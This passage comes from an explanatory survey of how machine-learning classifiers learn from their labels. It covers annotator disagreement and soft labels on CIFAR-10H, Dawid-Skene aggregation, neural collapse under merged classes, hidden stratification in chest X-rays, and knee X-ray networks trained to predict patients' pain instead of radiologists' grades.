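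| Hard label redrawn from the spread on each pass | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Networks trained on each picture's own spread of labels predict people's answers clearly better than networks trained on the class average, so they did learn something about which pictures are unclear. On the new photographs, training on each picture's own spread has almost no advantage over the class average with VGG, and with the ResNet variant it does worse than both the class average and mixup. Much of the improvement on new photographs may therefore come from learning which classes resemble each other, or simply from softer targets.

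A teacher network's soft labels are another easily obtained substitute for human answers. Averaging the predictions of all eight network designs before any further training gave a loss of 0.41 against the human answers. VGG alone did better after training on the spreads of human answers, though it had also seen 9,000 more pictures.

These comparisons did not include uniform label smoothing. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested it in *Same Target, Different Basins*, training a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures. The last column of their results shows how well the network's uncertainty about a picture tracks people's disagreement about it, with 1 being a perfect match. They measure both by *entropy*, −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

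| Training target | Loss against human answers | Accuracy | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Full spread | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| Hard label redrawn on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Smoothing brought the network's answers closer to people's on average, but made its uncertainty a worse guide to which pictures people find unclear. Mixup had the highest accuracy, so anyone who needs only the top answer could use it and save the $3,900.

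Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the spreads among all the pictures, and accuracy fell to 12 per cent. This is not strong evidence that each picture needs its own spread, because the shuffle gave most cats the spread of some other class, so the network was in effect learning random labels. Shuffling the cats' spreads only among cats would have been a fairer test, and Peterson and colleagues' class average comes closer to it.

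The last row of each table shows that a network can learn the spread from hard labels if they change during training. In the example, the blurry picture would be labelled "cat" on about 60 per cent of passes through the data and "dog" on the rest. If the network outputs 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the gradient for cat is −0.4 on the "cat" passes and 0.6 on the "dog" passes. The average is zero, the same as with the soft label. Disagreement disappears when a picture keeps one label throughout training, and the loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 50 passes before redrawing it.

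This also helps to reconcile CIFAR-10H with CIFAR-10N, where human errors clearly lowered accuracy. In CIFAR-10N, a picture that fooled its annotators had one fixed wrong label. In CIFAR-10H, the same kind of mistake makes up a minority of the target, and the official class usually still has the highest probability.

### Working out whom to believe

Majority vote gives a careless worker's label the same weight as an expert's. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to weight workers differently without knowing any of the right answers. Their paper dealt with patient records, where the patient's true response is often unavailable.

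The method begins with a rough guess at the true labels, usually the share of votes for each class. Treating this guess as correct, it estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, which gives the chance that she answers "dog" when the truth is cat, and so on for every pair of classes. It also estimates how common each class is. It then goes back to the pictures and recalculates the probability of each true label:

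P(truth is c) ∝ π_c × Π_w e_w(k_w, c)

Here π_c is the frequency of class c, and e_w(k_w, c) is the probability that annotator w would give her answer, k_w, if the true class were c. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, which in turn give better probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the values stop changing. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, includes the procedure in its software for combining workers' answers.

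Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, one annotator is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate annotator says "cat" and the other two say "dog". The score for cat is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the score for dog is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the picture is a cat with probability 0.89, although the majority said "dog". A worker who clicks at random is equally likely to give a particular answer whatever the picture shows, so her answers multiply every score by the same amount and don't change the probabilities.

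The method assumes that each picture has exactly one true label and that, given that label, annotators make their mistakes independently. If 50 annotators, each right 60 per cent of the time, cast 30 votes for cat and 20 for dog, cat leads by ten votes. The odds in favour of cat are then (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the method turns a 60 to 40 split into 98 per cent certainty. If the annotators are right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are over a million to one.

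For a blurry photograph, the assumption of one true label holds because the camera was pointed at a particular animal. But the annotators' answers aren't independent, since all 50 people are looking at the same blur, and another 50 would probably divide in much the same way. The assumption of one true label fails when people understand the class differently. If 30 people count a toy gun as a gun and 20 do not, neither group has made a mistake for the method to correct.

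*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows this collapse in real data, though for text rather than images. More than 100 people had judged whether each of 350 conversations with a chatbot was safe. Dawid and Skene's method assigned a probability of over 99 per cent to a single answer for 98 per cent of the conversations. It treated people as unreliable if they often answered "safe" when the majority did not. Kohli points out that this is a failure only if one wants to keep the disagreement, since the method did what it was designed to do.

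### Careless answers, unclear pictures and different concepts

How to treat a split vote depends on why people disagreed. Sometimes a careless worker clicks the wrong name or does not look properly. These errors are mostly random, so a few more answers will outweigh them. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reserves "error" for such mistakes and calls other disagreement *human label variation*.

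People may label a picture differently because it is unclear or because they draw the category boundary in different places. When a picture is unclear, even careful people disagree, and one person might well answer differently on another day. A sharper photograph would settle that kind of disagreement, but it would not help two people who disagree about whether a wolf is a dog, since each may be perfectly consistent. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) has examples of both kinds from a study of errors in machine vision, including a poor-quality "selfie" and the label "construction worker", which means different things to different people. An artistic picture of a bird got a divided vote in one of the study's tasks and a clear yes in the other, so the wording or setting of a question can also change people's answers.

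A soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 is the same in all these cases. For an unclear picture, it reasonably summarises how unsure a typical annotator would be. But if 60 per cent of people count wolves as dogs and 40 per cent do not, every annotator has a firm answer. A network that outputs 0.6 for every wolf has then learned how common each concept of a dog is, not a boundary that any annotator uses.

The disagreement in CIFAR-10H probably comes mostly from unclear pictures, since the images are small, the annotators were given attention tests, and the classes are as distinct as frog and truck. The spread of labels for each picture cannot confirm this on its own. Confirming it would require following individual annotators across pictures or asking them again with better photographs.

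### Keep the spread or settle on an answer?

Plank accepts that a single answer makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", where people largely agree. She argues for keeping the spread of answers when several are plausible. In those cases, a majority label hides the alternatives from the network, and also from anyone who tests it, because a minority answer is marked just as wrong as an absurd one. She asks researchers to publish every annotator's answers so that others can decide how to combine them. She also says that separating errors from real variation is still unsolved. This matters a good deal for her proposal, because the spread includes careless clicks too.

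Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add that majority labels can contradict each other. If different people judge two posts containing the same insult, the majority may label one as hate speech and not the other, even though each annotator was consistent. People with relevant experience can also be outvoted. In one project on gang-related tweets, annotators from the communities discussed gave different labels from graduate students, and such annotators would be a small minority on most crowdsourcing sites.

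Their solution gives each annotator a separate output on top of shared inner layers, and trains that output only on that annotator's labels. On seven yes-or-no tasks about hate speech and emotion, this did as well as or better than training on majority labels. Disagreement among the outputs also matched human disagreement more closely than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did. This approach avoids averaging different concepts into one that nobody holds. However, all seven tasks used text, and the method needs enough labels from each person. In the hate-speech data, 18 annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each.

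Medicine is the best case for a single answer. A patient either has retinal damage from diabetes or does not, and a clinic has to decide whether to refer them. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia, two trained optometrists graded each eye photograph independently, and a senior eye specialist settled their disagreements. A soft label would have given the specialist's opinion no more weight than anyone else's. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* found that even specialists who treat the disease every day differ considerably in how they grade photographs of it. It recommends special training, with several graders and a final arbiter for difficult cases.

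An arbiter's answer is still a judgement, however. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the graders who set the reference answers for eye-image software usually looked at the same images as the software, so even a senior grader could not see damage that an image did not show. Of the 167 datasets in the review, 17 per cent had a single grader, so there was no recorded disagreement to settle. The others used majority votes, discussion, repeated review or a senior clinician, so "adjudicated" can mean different things.

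Adjudication is worth paying for when the right label is a matter of fact and someone is better able to determine it than the original annotators. That is true of diabetic eye disease and terrier breeds, but much less so of toy guns. Even when adjudication is worthwhile, discarding the original grades saves nothing, because someone has already paid for them. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) mathematically compares training on every annotator's label with training on combined labels. In their model, using every label makes it easier to get calibrated probabilities, and it takes less data if the assumed labelling process is correct. Using combined labels leads to slower learning but works better when that assumption is wrong.

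### Recent experiments, mostly on text

For *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures to cover every level of annotator disagreement. They kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on its representations. Accuracy was 78.5 per cent when they trained on majority labels and 78.1 per cent when they trained on the full spread of annotators' answers, a difference well within chance. But training on the spread brought the predictions closer to people's answers and raised the correlation with human disagreement from 0.35 to 0.49.

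Singh and colleagues conclude that where people legitimately disagree, their spread of answers is the correct target, not an estimate of one. This is convincing for politeness, which one of their text datasets covers. But a blurry animal was in fact a cat or a dog, so the spread of answers is only the truth about the annotators. Peterson took a similar view to Singh's in *To See Like a Human*, a Princeton feature (Beck, 2021), where he said that a perfect model "should be confused, because the world is confusing, intrinsically". In CIFAR-10, at least some of the confusion comes from the images' low resolution.

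In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people relabelled handwritten digits. They were unanimous on 60 per cent of the MNIST pictures. In a second set, which came with computer-generated probabilities, they disagreed about 81 per cent of the pictures, and their most common answer differed from the original label for about a third of the set. Computer-generated probabilities are evidently a poor substitute for human ones when the pictures are ambiguous.

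The remaining results here are for text only. Kohli used 3,113 pairs of sentences, and for each pair 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Training on the spread of answers gave a correlation of 0.64 with human disagreement. Label smoothing, tried at five strengths, gave correlations between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than hard labels. Ten annotators per pair gave about 91 per cent of the improvement in matching people's answers, but only 74 per cent of the improvement in identifying which pairs people disagreed on. Identifying those pairs took 20 to 50 annotators, because the minority answers are the hardest to estimate from a small sample.

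*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a public competition that covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and the same kind of sentence pairs. Fifteen teams tried to predict the spread of answers, and most also tried to predict each annotator's answer. The three best teams worked out the spread from their predictions for individuals. The winner showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers, which helped a great deal, but adding the annotator's age, gender and similar details made almost no difference.

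Individual annotators' answers were still hard to predict. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the winning system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well any system would predict the answers of new annotators.

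Training on disagreement can also have drawbacks. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators had.

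## Merged classes: what a network learns about distinctions its labels leave out

A class list can leave out distinctions that every annotator sees. If the list offers only "dog", a picture of a beagle and a picture of a poodle get the same label. A label for a broad class that contains several distinguishable kinds is called a *coarse label*. To find out whether a network learns the missing distinctions anyway, researchers merge classes in a labelled dataset, train the network on the merged labels, and use the original labels to look for the original classes in its representations.

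Merging classes removes the part of the training loss that depends on telling them apart. Suppose a network gives a picture of a beagle a probability of 0.3 for beagle, 0.5 for poodle and 0.2 for cat. With separate labels for the breeds, the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.204. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits this loss into two terms. The first is the loss for the broad class, −ln 0.8 = 0.223, because the two breeds together have a probability of 0.8. The second is the loss for how the network divides that 0.8 between the breeds, −ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.981. If both breeds are labelled "dog", only the first term remains, and telling beagles from poodles does not lower the loss.

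### Neural collapse

Late in training, networks seem to discard such differences. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three designs on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They continued long after the networks had learned to classify almost every training picture correctly. In this late phase, the representations of training pictures with the same label moved together until they nearly coincided. The class averages also spread out evenly. Measured from the overall average, they had equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approached

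−1 / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. These are the widest equal angles possible. Each class's output weights lined up with its average, so the network in effect chose the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues called the whole pattern *neural collapse*.

With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/9, so the mean for cats ends up as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks. The one-hot targets are evenly spaced in the same way.

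A network can minimize its loss without keeping the pictures of a class apart. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant, and the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the outputs, so the loss at the average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses. If the earlier layers are flexible enough to move every picture of a class to the class average, doing so cannot raise the average loss. A recent textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), describes the result as an encoder that maps each class to essentially one code word. If that were exactly true, a network trained on merged classes would retain no information about the original ones.

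### Ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*. They merged CIFAR-10's classes into five pairs by their positions in the class list: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They called the resulting dataset Coarse CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on its five labels until it classified every training picture correctly. By the usual measures, the network's representations had collapsed into five groups.

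To look for the original classes, the team took each group separately and used t-SNE to arrange its pictures on a plane, keeping pictures with similar representations close together. They then used k-means, a clustering method, to divide each group into two clusters, which gave ten reconstructed labels in all. They trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the original representations, without changing the rest of the network, and tested it on CIFAR-10's ordinary test pictures.

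It put more than 93 per cent of them in the right one of the ten original classes, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A classifier that always found the right pair and then guessed between its two classes would have scored 50 per cent.

The clusters had no names, so Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching them to the classes and kept the best one. With two clusters in each of five groups, there are 2^5 = 32 possible matchings, so choosing one used five bits of information from the true labels. The merged labels had left out one bit for each of the 50,000 training pictures, and the network must have learned nearly all of this missing information from the pictures.

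The team also tracked the average squared distance between the representations of each pair of original classes during training. Pictures of the same original class came together first, followed by pictures from merged classes, such as airplanes and dogs. At the end of training, an airplane was still closer on average to other airplanes than to the dogs that shared its label, and this remained true after 1,000 passes through the data.

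### How a distinction can survive in a representation

Representations can pass the usual test for collapse and still keep the original classes apart, because the test compares the spread within a class with the distance between classes. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and airplanes and dogs share one label. The airplanes lie around (5, 0.1), the dogs around (5, −0.1), and a second merged class around (−5, 0). Each number is normally distributed around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance within the airplane-and-dog class is 0.1² + 2 × 0.02² = 0.0108. The variance between the two merged classes is 25, more than 2,000 times as large, so the class appears to have collapsed. But a rule that uses only the sign of the second number will confuse airplanes and dogs about three times in ten million, since zero is five standard deviations from either centre.

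If the output weights are (1, 0) for the first merged class and (−1, 0) for the second, an average airplane and an average dog both get the outputs 5 and −5, so these outputs don't show that the network has separated them. A new output with weights (0, 100) would give 10 for the airplane and −10 for the dog. Training this new output doesn't change the earlier layers, so a linear classifier is a fair test of what a representation already contains.

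A real network has much more room for this. The last inner layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 numbers, while five outputs have only four independent differences between them. Softmax probabilities depend only on those differences, so a representation can move in at least 508 independent directions without changing any probability. The loss doesn't push a representation along these directions, because its gradient is a combination of the differences between the classes' output weights. Variation along them can still change as a side effect of training, or shrink if the training method penalises large weights.

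*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports this kind of separation in a model trained to match pictures of living things with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, the model still represented differences in appearance within a species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. However, its targets came from text, which its designers think helped it avoid collapse, so an ordinary classifier may keep less of the variation within each class.

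### Why airplanes and dogs stay apart

Airplanes and dogs share few features that would distinguish them from birds, ships and trucks, so a network that has to give them the same label will probably detect each kind separately and combine them only near the output. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this for a small network with one inner layer. Their data formed four round clusters of points, with two clusters under each label. During training, the inner units came to respond more to the centre of a cluster than to the random variation of single points. Points from the same cluster therefore got much more similar representations than points from different clusters with the same label.

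The proof assumes that the cluster centres are at right angles, so the merged clusters have no direction in common. This assumption is reasonable for airplanes and dogs, but not for two breeds of terrier.

Yang and colleagues therefore turned to CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 broad classes of five each. A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 official labels separated only some of the original classes. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles, but kept both separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters, while the other invertebrates in their group were more distinct. When the team merged the 100 classes into 20 groups at random, the original classes separated much more clearly.

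The overlap between crabs and lobsters shows only that the difference between them was not prominent enough to form separate clusters. The network may still have encoded the difference, and a classifier trained on some crab and lobster labels might find it. But without such labels, clustering would not have revealed that the class contained two kinds of animal.

The main experiment was also easier than most practical cases because Yang and colleagues knew that each merged class had exactly two parts and set the clustering method to find two. Someone who receives a dataset with the label "dog" usually doesn't know how many parts that class has.

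The result held when the researchers paired the CIFAR-10 classes at random and when they used another network design, DenseNet. It did not hold for VGG, where pictures from two merged classes came together as early and as closely as pictures from a single original class. The researchers could not explain this difference. All three designs were trained on the same pictures and labels, so whether a network kept the original classes separate also depended on its inductive bias. In ResNet-18, the strength of the effect also varied with the training settings.

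### Splitting a class at random

In the reverse test, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two, so that half the cats had one label and half had another. Nothing in a picture shows which half it belongs to, so a network can fit the 20 labels only by memorising each picture's label, as it does with random labels.

Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters, one for each original class. The two halves of a class later moved apart, but they remained closer to each other than to other classes. As in Coarse CIFAR-10, the representations reflected the structure of the pictures before that of the labels. The two experiments suggest that pictures and labels both affect how a network arranges its representations. By the end of training, the labels had drawn airplanes towards dogs and moved some cats away from other cats.

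### What the outputs alone can reveal

The theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, under which a classifier recovers the hidden factors behind its pictures, also seems to explain how a network can learn more than its labels contain. It works differently, though, because the information passes through the outputs. The theorem describes each picture by a point z on a sphere, whose coordinates are the hidden factors. The members of class c scatter around a centre v_c, with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. If the classes are equally common, the chance that a picture with factors z belongs to class c is

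p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ_j exp(κ v_j·z)

This is a softmax with logits κ v_c·z. The loss is lowest when the network gives these probabilities, so its logits, w_c·h, must then equal κ v_c·z up to a constant shared by all classes. If enough classes have centres in different directions, these equations determine a linear relation between h and z.

Recovering d factors takes at least d + 1 classes. With two classes, only the direction between their centres can be recovered. In the simulations with five factors and ten classes, a linear map from the representation explained 97.5 per cent of the variance in the factors. When the clusters were changed to a shape that the theorem does not cover, recovery sometimes stayed the same and sometimes fell to about 85 per cent.

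The theorem can't explain Coarse CIFAR-10, because a class made of airplanes and dogs has two centres instead of one, and the best output is the same for both halves. The theorem is also hard to apply to a fully collapsed network. The theorem assumes neighbouring clusters overlap, so that the correct probabilities vary between pictures in a class. A network that fits every training label with near certainty no longer gives those probabilities.

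Representations often keep information that the labels leave out. Reizinger and colleagues trained a CNN to name only the category of a computer-drawn object. A linear map could predict the object's size and rotation from the CNN's representation with correlations of 0.99 and 0.93, compared with 0.21 and 0.04 from the raw pixels. On a set of real photographs, the correlations for an object's horizontal and vertical position were 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 from the pixels. This test did not include an untrained CNN, so some of the improvement may come from the network's design rather than training.

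### Learning from fewer classes

*Pre-training* is the first round of training for a network that is later adapted to another task. Its labels can matter even if nobody will use those classes again.

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) pre-trained one AlexNet on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and another on the same pictures grouped into 127 broader classes. After further training to find objects in a different set of photographs, the 1,000-class network scored 58.3 and the 127-class network 55.5, while a network without pre-training scored 41.3. On a task with 397 kinds of scene, the scores were 52.2, 48.7 and 35.7, respectively. On both tasks, pre-training with 127 classes gave roughly four fifths of the improvement that pre-training with all 1,000 did.

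They also tested whether the coarse network could recognise the original classes it had never been given as labels, such as macaques and giant schnauzers. They compared pictures by their activations in an inner layer and assigned each one the class of the most similar labelled picture. Accuracy was only about 15 per cent lower than with a network trained on the 1,000 classes. These broad classes contained things that resemble one another, unlike the merged pairs in Coarse CIFAR-10, so a network can also retain differences between similar kinds. But this method needs labelled examples of each kind, and the experiments used only one network design, which is now very old.

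Networks trained on the 1,000 original classes also learned some of the broader ones. When they misclassified a mammal, fruit or bird, their answer often still fell within the right broad class. This was not true of tools and home appliances, which people group by use and which look much less alike.

Later work found that merging classes did more harm. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pre-trained vision transformers, a larger and newer kind of network, on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many pictures as ImageNet. They kept the pictures the same and merged classes by moving up the WordNet hierarchy, then trained each network further on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

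| Classes in pre-training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| No ImageNet-21k, only ImageNet's 1,000 | 77.91% |

With 519 classes or fewer, the extra pictures brought no benefit. This result probably differs from Huh and colleagues' partly because the final task was different. Telling apart ImageNet's many dog breeds requires finer distinctions than finding objects or recognising scenes, and coarse labels leave those distinctions out.

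Hong and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which every ordinary picture of a cat contains one feature common to all cats and another found only in its breed. The common feature appears in many more training pictures, so a network learns it faster and can soon use it to separate cats from dogs. They prove that, under their assumptions, a network trained on ordinary pictures with coarse labels practically never learns the breed features. It then often fails on difficult pictures that lack the common feature. A network trained on breed labels learns both features and classifies such pictures correctly.

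Their proof appears to contradict Yang and colleagues', but the two models differ in what the merged classes share. Airplanes and dogs have no useful feature in common, so the network has to learn features of each. Crabs and lobsters may share a feature that is enough to predict the coarse label, and the network can then fit the label without learning their other features.

More labels are not always better. Hong and colleagues also pre-trained networks on pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, before training them to distinguish 11 broad groups. Biological categories worked best when there were more than about a hundred of them, but the error rose again when there were very many. Giving every picture its own label worked very badly, and assigning class numbers at random was worse than all the other groupings. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem allows a separate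 label for every picture, but real training evidently fell well short of the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that the network reaches the lowest possible loss over a whole population, with many altered copies of each picture sharing its label.

### Patients the average hides

In medicine, a coarse label can group patients who need urgent treatment with others who have already had it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call such unrecognised subclasses *hidden stratification*. Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain.

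A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed showed no chest drain. He then recorded which of the test images labelled "pneumothorax" showed a drain. The table gives the results for this network and two others. For the chest and limb X-rays, the score is the chance that the network ranks an image with the condition above one without it. For the hip X-rays, it is the share of fractures the network found.

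| X-rays and label | All cases | An easy subclass | A hard subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, "pneumothorax" | 0.87 | 0.94 (with a drain) | 0.77 (no drain) |
| Hip, "fracture" | 0.981 | 1.000 (moderately displaced) | 0.900 (subtle) |
| Limbs, "abnormal" | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal hardware) | 0.76 (degenerative disease) |

Drains were visible in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90 per cent of the time in images with a drain and 60 per cent in images without one. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated, so the network was less reliable for the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

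An average can hide a complete failure on a small subclass. Of the 643 hip fractures, 38 were subtle. A network that missed all 38 and found the rest would still have found 94 per cent of the fractures.

Labelling errors contributed, as well as coarse labels. In the limb X-rays, the original labels marked only 60 per cent of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports, which would make this a systematic label error. They think the omission matters little for patients, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

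In Coarse CIFAR-10, the output did not have to differ between airplanes and dogs. The chest network's output also had no class for drains, but the network seems to have used them as evidence of pneumothorax, much as a network could use a hospital's markers as evidence of pneumonia. Using drains this way would raise its score on a test set labeled only for pneumothorax.

Clustering the representations can help find such cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images this way and compared a cluster where the network made many errors with one where it made few. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of images in the high-error cluster and 84 per cent in the low-error cluster. The same method did not usefully separate the known subclasses in the limb X-rays.

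*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subset separately, which requires a record of who belongs to it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records developers can most easily get do not always match the groups on which a system fails. Clustering may not reveal these groups either. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training encourages networks to disregard variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a hospital takes its images. Such a difference can lower a network's accuracy and still be hard to find in its representations.

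## Knee X-rays: the same images trained on a doctor's grade or a patient's pain

Even an accurate, finely divided label can record something other than what a classifier's users want to know. Knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint's cartilage breaks down, is a good case to study because researchers have trained networks on the same kind of X-ray to predict either the grade a radiologist gives the image or the pain the patient reports.

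### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

In 1957, Kellgren and Lawrence published the grading scale that is named after them. They were studying rheumatism in coal miners in north-west England and measured how consistently readers graded X-rays of eight joints, according to *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis*. For the main joint of the knee, the correlation between readers was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. The World Health Organization adopted the scale as its standard in 1961, and it is still the usual one. *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* lists the signs for each grade.

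| Grade | Bony spurs | Gap between the bones | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, normal | none | normal | none |
| 1, doubtful | possible | doubtful narrowing | none |
| 2, mild | clear | possible narrowing | none |
| 3, moderate | moderate | definite narrowing | some hardened bone, possibly misshapen bone ends |
| 4, severe | extensive | pronounced narrowing | severely hardened bone, misshapen bone ends |

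The gap between the bones matters because it narrows as the cartilage wears away. The grade does not take pain into account and often does not match it. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of the disease, some patients had severe pain in a grade 0 knee and others had no pain in a grade 4 knee.

### A difference in pain that the grade leaves unexplained

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. Doctors have tended to blame causes outside the knee, such as stress, which assumes that the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Nature Medicine).

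The researchers used X-rays of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, all of whom had the disease or were at high risk of it. Each patient had answered questions about pain in each knee during everyday movements, and the answers gave each knee a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). The team trained and adjusted its networks on 2,877 patients and tested them on the other 1,295. Of the test patients, 16 per cent were Black, 39 per cent had incomes below $50,000 and 38 per cent had no college degree.

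The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It predicted the pain score for one knee using only an X-ray of both knees. To steer it towards medically meaningful features, the team also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, such as the size of particular spurs. Pain was therefore the main target, but it did not fully replace the grade.

The team then fitted the equation

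pain = a + b × group + c × severity

where group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and severity is either the grade or the network's prediction. The number b is the difference in pain that remains between patients whose knees have the same severity. To give the grade a fair chance, they first converted each of its five levels into the pain score it best predicted in the training data. They repeated the calculation for income and education.

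| Groups compared | Difference in pain score | Left at equal grade | Left at equal network score | Accounted for by grade | Accounted for by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The estimates are imprecise. For race, the network's share could plausibly be from 33 to 56 per cent, and the grade's from 3 to 16 per cent.

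Neither score predicts an individual's pain well. The network accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade for 10 per cent. A score can still account for much of a difference between groups, because individual variation largely averages out. The drop in b equals c times the difference between the groups' average severity scores. For the network, c was about 0.9 and b fell by 4.5 points, so the pain it predicted must have been about 5 points more severe for Black patients on average.

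The network's advantage came from ranking the knees differently, not from having a finer scale. When the team divided its predictions into five levels, each containing as many knees as the corresponding grade, the levels still accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in pain. They matched the radiologist's grade for only 49 per cent of knees.

To check their training method, Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade. It accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in grades and made smaller errors than earlier networks built for that purpose, which shows that the design could learn the radiologists' scheme from these images. A network that reproduced every grade perfectly would have left the same 9.7-point racial difference as the grades themselves.

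### Race, clinics and body weight

A network could also reduce b by recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. It would then account for the difference without finding anything wrong with their knees.

Pierson and colleagues found that the network's predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, income group and education, with c falling only from 0.94 to 0.83. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each group, so it must have learned something besides race.

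These checks do not rule out that race contributed to the 43 per cent. If 2 of the 5 points by which the network's predictions differed came from recognising race, only the other 3 would reflect the knee. The network's true share would then be 0.9 × 3 / 10.6, or about 25 per cent. Even then, its predictions could still work well within each group.

The team got better evidence by removing every Black patient from the training set, so that the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for about 20 per cent of the racial difference in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team concluded that diverse training data helped the networks find causes of pain that the grade does not capture. That may be right, but those networks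 could also have learned race as a shortcut, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, so the 20 per cent figure is safer.

Scanner and clinic cues, which misled the pneumonia networks, seem to matter less here. The team trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. On average, the network accounted for 31 per cent of the racial difference in pain at the site left out of training, compared with 7 per cent for the grade. Body weight is related to pain and can be detected from X-rays, but the network still predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of similar weight.

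### A wrong label and a badly chosen target

A label is wrong if the labelling rule, applied correctly, would give a different one, as when a radiologist overlooks a clear bone spur and records grade 0. A target is badly chosen if even correct labels don't measure what the model's users need to know. If a knee hurts because of damage that shows on the X-ray but is not among the Kellgren-Lawrence signs, grade 0 may be the correct label, and a network trained on such labels will learn to ignore the damage.

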